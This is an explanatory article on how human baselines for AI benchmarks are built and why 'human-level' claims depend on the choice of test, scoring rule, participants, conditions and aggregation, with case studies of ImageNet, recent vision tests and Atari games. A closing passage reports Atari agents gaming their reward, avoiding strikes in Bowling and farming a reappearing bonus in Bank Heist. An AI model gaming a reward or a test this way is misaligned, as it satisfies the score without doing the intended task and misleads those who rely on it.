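# Human baselines in AI evaluation: why they exist for particular tasks and not for general capability

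## What a human baseline is and what it takes to build one

A human baseline is a measurement of how well people perform on a test. Researchers collect it to compare an artificial intelligence (AI) system's score with people's scores on the same questions. When a company or newspaper reports that a system has reached "human level", it usually means that the system has matched or passed the score that some group of people once got on a particular test.

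According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, the best systems meet or exceed human performance on long-running tests of image classification, language understanding and general knowledge, and by 2025 they had reached or approached it on PhD-level science questions. The survey plots each result as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means a score 5% above the human one. Yet the best model at reading analogue clocks scored 50.1%, against 90.1% for people. Whether a system is above human level therefore depends on the test and, though this is less familiar, on which people it is compared with.

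A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A human baseline should represent the performance of a reference population, such as all adults or practising radiologists, and the people who take the test stand in for that population. Most benchmarks consist of narrow tasks, for which the designers fixed the inputs, permitted answers and scoring rule in advance. Even a very hard multiple-choice chemistry question is narrow in this sense. General capability is the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide and open-ended range of tasks.

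An AI system with roughly the human range of abilities is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and can take over almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel that put more weight on learning to solve unfamiliar problems. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, define the milestone as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have.

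### Five choices behind the number

Building a human baseline requires choosing the tasks, the scoring rule, the participants, the test conditions, and how to combine individual results into one figure. Each choice can change the human score, sometimes by more than the gap between human and machine that the baseline was meant to measure.

A human baseline depends on how the tasks were chosen. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark of questions that people should find easy. Four people, none of whom had written or reviewed that question, answered each of 315 draft questions using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They got 80.3% right. The designers then cut the set to 136 questions, dropping every one that fewer than three of the four had solved, which raised the human score to 90.8% on the same answers. This is a sensible way to build a test of easy questions, but the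 90.8% reflects the selection as much as the people's ability.

The scoring rule matters most where the right answer is a matter of judgement. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The problem is probably the answer key rather than the participants' judgement, since they gave an average supportiveness rating of 69 out of 100 to one remark that the key marks as unsupportive. A machine that had learned to reproduce such a key would score above the human baseline and be classed as superhuman.

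Published baselines have used anywhere from one person to thousands of online workers. The 5.1% error rate long quoted as human performance on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, comes from a single annotator. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that collected human scores from the literature in 2026, lists two for MATH, a set of competition problems: 40% from one computer science PhD student and 90% from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither score represents a wider population. For a general comparison, Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They argue that practical tasks require abilities that usually mature in adulthood and through schooling. This choice is defensible, but it excludes a large part of humanity.

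### The average person, the expert, the best person and the panel

An invented example shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of people and on the last of the five choices, how to combine their results. Suppose a test has ten questions and an AI system answers seven correctly. A large sample of the public averages four. Five experts also take the test, and all solve questions 1 to 5. One solves nothing else, one adds question 9, one adds question 10, one adds questions 6 and 7, and one adds questions 6, 7 and 8. Their scores are 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8.

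| Human baseline | Human score | Machine (7 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Average member of the public | 4 | above |
| Median expert | 6 | above |
| Best single expert | 8 | below |
| Panel of experts, credited with every question any member solved | 10 | below |
| Panel of experts, credited with questions a majority solved | 5 | above |

The two panels contain the same five people with the same answer sheets, but one scores twice as high as the other. Crediting a panel with every question that any member solved overstates its performance, because it gives the humans five attempts and the machine one. It also assumes that the group would recognise the right answer when only one member had it. Majority voting understates the panel's performance because it discards correct answers that only one specialist knows.

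Real baselines use both the best-person rule and the panel rule, and the difference between the two is sometimes small. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and defines the expert baseline as the best human attempt at each one. The best attempt can come from a different expert each time, so the overall human score may be one that no single expert achieved.

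Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had the same difficulty with FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It held a contest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which its *FrontierMath competition* notice dates to 30 March 2025. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts worked in eight teams on 23 questions for four and a half hours, with internet access but no generative AI. The average team solved 19%. The teams together solved 35%, counting any problem that at least one of them solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, the strongest model on the benchmark at the time, solved 22%, so whether it beat the humans depends on which of the two scores is used as the baseline.

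The lead over the average team was also less than one question out of 23 (22% against 19%), and Epoch AI called the two roughly level. It thought the average was too low as a baseline, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields, and the pooled figure too high, because eight teams had eight tries. Research-level problems also made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of the full benchmark. Reweighting for that difference raised the human figures to about 30% and 52%, but the same method put o4-mini at 37% when its actual score on the full benchmark was 19%, so the adjustment was unreliable. Epoch AI had designed the contest specifically to find a human baseline, but it settled on a wide range, "somewhere between 30-50%", as the most informative one.

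### Fair conditions

A comparison also requires people and machines to take the test under comparable conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in visual question answering. It tested people on 960 items, each a picture with a question about it, under four conditions. The picture stayed up either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the participant liked, and the question came either before or after the picture. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models tested on the same items, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second.

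The slower condition more closely matches how such models work, and Kang and colleagues recommend it as the standard, but its scores are not an upper limit on what people can do. On V\*, a benchmark whose questions depend on small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, while participants in the best of the four conditions reached 60.6%. The two figures come from different selections of items and different answer formats, but the most likely reason for the gap is that participants saw a small, fixed-size picture and could not zoom in to make out the details.

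Instructions and practice can also bias the result. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a study in which Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples before each question, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those in the human test.

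Human participants have their own handicaps, including fatigue, forgetting and, for some in online studies, small screens. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises researchers to give people and AI systems the same trials wherever possible, run a pilot first, shuffle the order of questions, and keep members of the research team out of the sample. Motivation and preparation also matter. The experts in *TasteVal* were paid to read in the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they saw their task, and then worked with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test.

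Equal access to tools is the hardest condition to define. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. They also want to test an AI system with whatever tools its makers built into it, and they acknowledge that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Time limits raise a similar problem. In the FrontierMath contest, o4-mini needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The same time limit for both would favour the model, and unlimited time would probably favour the people.

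### What the score is evidence of

A fair comparison shows who did better on a test, but not whether the test measures the ability in its title, which psychologists call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of grade-school word problems, and its score is the share of answers that match exactly. A model can get those answers by reasoning or by having seen the problems before. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with at least some evidence of construct validity.

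Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, objected to treating a handful of influential benchmarks as measures of general progress. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied the point to human comparisons in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), arguing that a system can beat people on a benchmark named after an ability without being better than them at the ability itself. She cites a program that successfully classified photographs of skin cancers, in part by noticing rulers, which appeared more often in the pictures of malignant tumours. Such a program could match a dermatologist's score on those photographs but, unlike the dermatologist, fail in a clinic without rulers.

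### How carefully researchers build baselines

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. It assesses them with a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline, drawn from the literatures on measurement theory and AI evaluation. The paper concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly, although claims of "super-human" performance often rest on them.

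The lay summary of *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* says that most of the comparisons are not very trustworthy, because many studies tested too few people and others in effect gave people and machines different tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists recurring faults that include samples that are small or made up of whoever was easy to reach, test items that differ between humans and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

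The sample size and the missing uncertainty are one problem, because the standard error of an average is the spread of individual scores divided by the square root of the number of people. If scores typically vary by 15 points from person to person, nine participants give a standard error of 5 points, and the true average could easily be ten points above or below the reported one. A model's three-point lead is then not meaningful evidence that it outperforms the average person. With 225 participants, the standard error falls to one point, and the same lead starts to be meaningful evidence.

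Other reviews indicate how widespread the gaps are. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined, 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Kang and colleagues audited 101 papers that introduced visual question benchmarks. Fifty-two had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and just one mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the reports.

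Reporting standards are meant to close that gap. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement. None of this is unusual in experimental psychology, but it costs money, especially when the participants are experts.

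### Why people want the comparison, and the case against it

The simplest reason to build a human baseline is that raw scores are hard to interpret without one. Teams of gifted mathematicians averaged 19% on FrontierMath, so a score of 22%, which would look like failure on its own, is slightly above the human average. Romero and colleagues consider human references critical for judging when AI can automate work that people now do, and for informing policymakers and the public about risks, because everyone has some intuition of what a person can do.

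Ying and colleagues separate human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which means showing similar errors and similar uncertainty. An employer who wants to automate a task may need only the first. But someone who hears "human-level" tends to assume the second, and to expect that a system with a lawyer's exam result will have a lawyer's other abilities. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) argues that the understanding a person needs to pass the bar exam carries over to legal practice, whereas a language model's pass is evidence only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions.

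Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the argument its most rigorous form. Strap a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, they suggest, and it may well display a number, but nobody would pronounce the robot dead if the number were zero. An intelligence or personality test is likewise an instrument that psychologists have calibrated on a particular human population. In the standard model, a person's answer to item *i* is

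X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the hidden trait, λ_i is how strongly the item reflects that trait, α_i is a constant and ε_i is noise. Psychologists estimate these values from human answers. To compare two groups on the trait, they need measurement invariance: members of both groups with the same ξ must have the same distribution of answers. If the λ values differ between people and language models, equal scores do not indicate equal amounts of the trait, and the trait may not exist in the models at all.

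Their example is a personality questionnaire with reversed items, so that agreement raises the score on some questions and lowers it on others. A system that always answers 4 on a five-point scale scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, which averages to 3 if there are equal numbers of each. Human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the system's score looks normal even though it reveals nothing about the system's personality.

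This objection is strong against claims about intelligence, understanding or personality. It is much weaker against the claim that a system answered more of these questions correctly than these people did under these conditions, because that claim doesn't depend on a hidden trait. Romero and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar worries and keep humans as the yardstick, but on scales calibrated to the world's population. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks rank machine-learning models usefully, but point out that those rankings hold from one test to the next only when the models have trained on the same data. People and language models have never learned from the same data, so a machine's lead over people on one benchmark is poor evidence that it would lead on another.

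## Image classification on ImageNet

In early 2015, researchers claimed for the first time that a program had beaten people on ImageNet, based on a comparison with the single annotator whose error rate was 5.1%. Other groups have since tested more people, collected new photographs and checked the official labels, so we can now assess the claim fairly precisely.

### The task and the scoring rule

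ImageNet contains over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, an annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog, "hook", "water bottle" and "restaurant". Every photograph has one official label, even if it shows things from several categories. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the organisers scored the programs on 100,000 others whose labels they kept secret.

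The contest ranked programs by top-5 error, the share of photographs whose official label was not among the five categories the program named. The extra guesses help when a photograph shows several objects, since a program can't know whether the official label for a picture of a desk is "desk", "laptop" or "mouse". They also let programs avoid some hard distinctions. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* that the list includes five kinds of turtle, so a program that names all five whenever it detects a turtle doesn't need to tell them apart.

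The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning entry's error rate as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014. The 2014 winner was GoogLeNet, a neural network from Google.

### One annotator at 5.1%

Andrej Karpathy worked in the Stanford laboratory that organised the contest, and he thought GoogLeNet's result would make sense only when compared with a human's. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) explains why people don't score 100%. To collect pictures of Border Terriers, for example, the organisers searched the web for the name and asked people whether each result showed one. Answering that yes-or-no question is much easier than choosing the right category out of 1,000, as the contest requires. Some mistakes also got through the filtering.

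Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the human test worked. A web page showed one test photograph beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with related categories grouped together and 13 example pictures for each. The annotator could scroll through the list or search it by name, and then chose five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, most often because they didn't know that the right category was on the list. Karpathy therefore practised on 500 photographs before labelling 1,500 from the test set. He averaged about one photograph a minute, or some 25 hours of work, though an unfamiliar kind of dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes.

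In 2014, Karpathy's five guesses missed the official label on 5.1% of the 1,500 photographs, while GoogLeNet missed it on 6.8%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.022).

A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same pictures. In nearly half of those errors, the annotator had overlooked the right category in the list. If this annotator had been the only person tested, GoogLeNet would have counted as superhuman before anyone claimed that a model was.

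The two annotators labelled 204 of the same photographs, and both missed the official label on five. Russakovsky and colleagues used this to estimate the error of an "optimistic" human at 2.4%. Because either person's answer counted, the two had up to ten guesses between them, while GoogLeNet had five. The estimate also depends on very few pictures, and the organisers judged that two of the five missed photographs had the wrong official label.

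Karpathy made about 76 errors, and most had little to do with eyesight. In 28 of them he confused similar categories, mainly of animals such as dogs, monkeys, snakes and birds. In another 18 he didn't know the right category was an option. Without those 46 errors, his error rate would have been about 2%. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, and 13% involved photographs with colour or contrast filters. None of Karpathy's errors came from failing to make out a small object. In a 2015 update to his post, he described human accuracy as a trade-off between effort and error rather than a single point, and the second annotator's result supports this.

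### The 2015 claim

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He, Zhang and colleagues, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the full test set. They said that, to their knowledge, this was the first published result to surpass humans on this challenge. The error was 0.16 percentage points lower than Karpathy's, a difference of two to three photographs in 1,500.

That is too small a margin to support the claim. When an error rate *p* comes from *n* photographs drawn at random, its standard error is

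√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0057

or 0.57 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 4.0% to 6.2%, and 4.94% lies well inside it. The network's own standard error was only 0.07 points, because the organisers scored it on 100,000 photographs. Nearly all the uncertainty is on the human side, and the data can't show whether Karpathy would have beaten the network on the full test set.

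This interval accounts only for chance variation in which photographs Karpathy was given. It leaves out differences between people, which nobody can estimate from one person's results. The second annotator's 12.0% error rate suggests that these differences are much larger than the chance variation.

The comparison was also between one person and six networks, which Kaiming He and colleagues combined to get 4.94%. Their best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation set, a separate collection of 50,000 photographs with published labels. Karpathy did slightly better than that network, though again by less than the uncertainty in his score.

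*Introduction to Computer Vision* says a different network, ResNet, was the first to beat the human figure. ResNet won the contest later in 2015 with an error of 3.57%. The textbook has the order of the announcements wrong, but the statistical case for ResNet is stronger, because 3.57% falls outside the interval around Karpathy's score. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

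He and colleagues subtitled their paper "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", but they wrote in the text that the result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. They said machines still made obvious errors in cases that people find trivial. Their system made no errors in 113 categories, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

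### Five trained labellers and a second set of photographs

Shankar and colleagues spent a year building a better baseline. They replaced top-5 error with multi-label accuracy, under which a person or program gives one answer per photograph and gets credit if it matches any of the correct labels. To find those labels, three of the researchers reviewed all 182,597 different predictions that 72 existing models had made on 40,683 photographs and judged each one right or wrong. They found that 18.2% of the photographs from the original validation set had more than one correct label.

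Five of the researchers then took the test. They practised on 3,000 photographs, with drills on groups such as terriers and monkeys, and wrote a 400-page guide to telling the categories apart. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per category, compared with Karpathy's 13. The three who had judged the labels avoided the data for six months beforehand to reduce the chance of remembering answers. Using authors as participants is normally bad practice, but Shankar and colleagues found it difficult to motivate anyone else to learn 1,000 categories and label thousands of pictures. The median participant spent 36 hours on the test.

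Each participant labelled 2,000 photographs. Half came from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a test set that four of the study's authors built in 2019 by following the original collection process as closely as possible. None of the participants had practised on ImageNetV2. The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent for the five participants and the best model in the study.

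| | All categories, original | All categories, ImageNetV2 | 590 object categories, original | 590 object categories, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

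On the original photographs, three of the five labellers beat the best model, so five years after the first claim of superhuman performance, the best model was about level with well-trained people. By the same scoring rule, the five labellers were 3 to 9 points better than the models of early 2015.

The labellers were still weakest on animals. All five got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, every labeller beat the best model. The best labeller beat it by 4.1 points on the original photographs and by 10.7 points on ImageNetV2.

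The results on the new photographs are the strongest evidence against the idea that equal scores mean equal ability. Every labeller's overall score changed by less than one point between the two sets, while the models lost between 5 and 8 points. Even the best model in the table, which was trained on a billion additional images from Instagram, lost 5.9 points. The best human score was 1.8 points above the best model on the original set and 7.1 points above it on ImageNetV2, although the new photographs were collected by nearly the same procedure. Part of the models' accuracy evidently depended on features of the original collection that people didn't rely on.

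### Errors in the answer key

As programs improved, it became harder to tell their mistakes from mistakes in the labels. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five experts examine all 676 mistakes that a large Google model had made on 20,000 photographs according to the labels from Shankar and colleagues. About 44% were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was acceptable or the official label was wrong or doubtful. The paper's title comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" and which the model called a "bagel". Of the remaining errors, about 40% were "major", meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong, as when the model classified pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

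Vasudevan and colleagues also scored a second, stronger model on the 1,000 original photographs from the human test. With the corrected labels it got 98.6%, against 97.4% for the best labeller. Its lead came entirely from photographs of living things, where it scored 98.4% against 95.4%. On objects the labeller was ahead by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one photograph. The model's overall lead may be slightly inflated, because the panel gave a second review to the models' wrong answers but not to the labeller's. Still, by 2022 the best models were probably more accurate than trained people on the original ImageNet task.

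Estimates of how many labels are wrong have risen as researchers have checked more closely. Russakovsky and colleagues found five wrong labels among the 1,500 photographs in Karpathy's test, or 0.3%, while inspecting the errors he and GoogLeNet made. Vasudevan and colleagues cite a later estimate of 5.83% for ImageNet. They also report that 797 photographs in the validation set also appear in the training set with a different label.

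*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check of the labels. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs, with suggestions from AI models. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. These validation-set rates can't be applied directly to top-5 error on the test set, but they are very large compared with the 0.16 percentage points that separated human and model error rates in 2015.

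Wrong labels lower some scores more than others, because a model trained on ImageNet can learn the habits of its labellers. Volkov and colleagues compared single-guess accuracy under the old and new labels, leaving out photographs with no valid category. EVA-02, a vision model trained on ImageNet, scored 91.3% with the old labels and 91.4% with the new ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Wrong labels probably also lower the scores of people who haven't learned ImageNet's conventions, though the study did not measure this.

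Volkov and colleagues estimate that label errors are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original set, so some of the drop in models' single-label scores must come from these errors. They can't explain much of the drop in the table above, because Shankar and colleagues had checked the labels of both sets and people scored the same on each.

How the question is posed also matters for general-purpose models. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had such models choose from four categories. Accuracy was 10–15% lower when the wrong options were easily confused with the right one than when they were random. They also asked trained annotators to reconsider difficult photographs on which OpenAI's older GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half of the cases, the annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. Disagreement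 with the answer key on such photographs is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong.

### From naming objects to seeing

A human baseline was unusually easy to build for ImageNet. People and programs could choose from the same closed list of 1,000 categories, and a computer could easily mark their answers by checking them against stored labels. Because all the laboratories used the same test set, they could compare their results with the results of Karpathy's 25 hours of work for years afterwards.

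Those conveniences also left most visual abilities untested. A program can do well on ImageNet without counting anything, following a line through a tangle, or working out what the people in a picture are doing. Studies from 2026 have tested some of these abilities, and the results vary widely.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that recent models describe scenes of complex social behaviour about as well as people, whereas earlier models' descriptions were significantly worse than even the lowest-ranked human ones.

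Programs also do well at recognising objects from their silhouettes, a task with 16 possible answers that resembles ImageNet. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, found that 34 of 45 models were more accurate than the ten people who had taken the same test. They then checked whether models and people failed on the same pictures, using a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

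Here c_obs is the share of pictures on which two observers agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pictures by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Only four of the 34 models were as consistent with people as people were with one another. The other 30 had passed human accuracy with a different pattern of errors from people's, so their scores are a poor guide to which pictures they will get wrong.

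People remain well ahead on other tasks. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a test of visual illusions and anomalies, people averaged 93.3% and the best of more than 20 models got 69.2%. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a viewer can combine local details into a whole. Seven people averaged about 66%, while three models got no more than 30% on 60 questions that some of those people also answered. Who does better depends on the type of question. The best model beat the human average by 88% to 71% on one of the 12 types and lost by 18% to 89% on another.

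*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people independently answered correctly. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them, even though one correct answer in three attempts was enough. It solved 83.4% of the questions about fine distinctions but only 27.5% of those about counting, and no other model did better at counting. The questions are not a fair sample of everyday vision, because Su and colleagues kept only those that people had solved and then removed ones that were too easy for models. But the results show that, in late 2026, leading models still failed at many visual tasks that people find easy. One question shows three trays and asks how many eggs they can hold, whereas on ImageNet a program would only have had to name something in the picture.

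## Atari games and the human-normalised score

ImageNet has one kind of task, so one error rate is enough to compare people with programs. Video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, gave researchers dozens of different tasks, such as boxing, skiing and navigating a maze. In 2013, Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs these games and gives a program access to the screen, score and controls. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) repeats the original case for using the games: they are varied enough to support a claim of generality, each is interesting enough to resemble a practical problem, and outsiders designed them, which protects the test from the experimenters' bias.

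Each Atari game has its own scoring scale. A good human score is about 12 in Boxing and about 42,000 in Seaquest, so an average of raw scores would be meaningless.

### One tester and two hours of practice

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented DQN, a neural network that learns a game by trial and error from the picture and the score. They tested it on 49 games and rescaled each result so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula for this human-normalised score:

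100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

The human player was a single professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 recorded rounds of at most five minutes each, with the sound off and no pausing, saving or reloading. The tester's average score over those rounds became the human baseline for that game. DQN had about 38 days of play on each game. It got at least 75% of the tester's score, which Mnih and colleagues counted as human level, on 29 of the 49 games.

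Two hours is a short time to learn a game, and other players can beat the tester's scores. In Frostbite, the tester averaged 4,335 points. The cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum played it for *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). Ullman scored 7,810 after about 15 minutes of practice, and Tenenbaum scored 6,710 after no more than 20. These are single sessions compared with an average, but they suggest that 100% on Frostbite is the level of a competent beginner.

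A given percentage also means different things in different games, because it depends on how much room the tester left above the human score. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses a table of these reference scores, with 0.1 for random play and 12.1 for the human in Boxing. The highest possible score there is 100, which works out at 832%. In Skiing, random play gets −17,098.1, the human −4,336.9 and a perfect run −3,272, so the most that any agent can reach is

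100 × (−3,272 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) ≈ 108%

An agent at 400% in Boxing is therefore far from perfect, while one at 105% in Skiing has almost nothing left to gain.

### Mean, median and the worst games

Human-normalised scores put every game on the same scale, but researchers still have to combine dozens of percentages into a single headline figure. An agent might, for example, score 2,000%, 90% and 20% on three games.

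| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 703% |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 153% |
| Median | 90% |
| Mean after capping each score at 100% | 70% |
| Games above human level | 1 of 3 |

The agent is seven times as good as a human according to the first row, but worse than a human according to the third. If it doubled its score on the first game, the mean would rise to 1,370% and the median would stay the same. The median would also stay the same if the agent lost all its skill at the third game. The capped mean counts any score above human level as 100%, so it reaches 100% only when the agent matches or beats the human on every game.

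The choice determined which of DeepMind's agents looked best in 2020. Agent57 was the first to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared it with MuZero, an earlier agent that plans using a learned model of the game.

| Human-normalised score over 57 games | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
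| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% |
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% |

MuZero does best on the two most common summaries. It scored 27,469% on Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture, a game in which an agent must explore for a long time before it earns any points. Agent57 does better on the bottom three rows, which are the relevant ones for a claim about breadth.

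Researchers now tend to publish several summaries together. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) gives the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from a target such as human level).

### How much practice Agent57 needed

Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames of play. It passed the baseline on Skiing last, after 78 billion frames, partly because the penalty for a missed gate arrives only at the end of the run. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is about 2.6 years and 41 years of continuous play on a single game, while the tester had two hours. Agent57's reported scores are also the best averages it reached at any point in training, which is more generous than the plain average used for the tester.

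Within three years, DeepMind had sharply reduced the amount of play an agent needed to beat the human baseline. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that did so on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play per game, which is still about 900 times as long as the human tester practised.

Comparing practice time is also imperfect, because the tester had a lifetime of experience before the two hours began. A person already knows to climb a ladder and avoid a skull, while these agents start without that knowledge. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) tested a program called EMPA, which builds a model of a game's rules and uses it to explore and plan. EMPA learned more efficiently than people on roughly two-thirds of 90 simple games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs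 on 79 of the 90. Much of the gap in practice time therefore probably comes from prior knowledge, though EMPA doesn't show how a program could acquire that knowledge itself.

### World records as the baseline

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argued that outscoring a tester with two hours of practice did not justify calling an agent "superhuman". They used the human world record as the baseline instead, and found one for 58 of 61 games. On the tester-based scale, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%.

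They then rescaled the agents' scores so that the world record was 100%. Rainbow's median fell to 2.83%, and it beat the record on three games. Their own improved version, Rainbow-IQN, had a median of 3.13% and beat the record on four. Its mean was 30.89%, about ten times its median, so the choice between mean and median still mattered under the new baseline.

Time limits also affect scores. In a few easy games, such as Atlantis, a good agent never loses, so its score grows with the time allowed. The same agent scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. Because people had set the records over several hours, Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit and instead stopped a game after five minutes without any points.

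The detailed results explain some of the low scores. DQN and Rainbow treat every reward as if it were worth one point, so in Bowling the agent learned to knock pins down one at a time and avoid strikes. In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and kept collecting it until time ran out.

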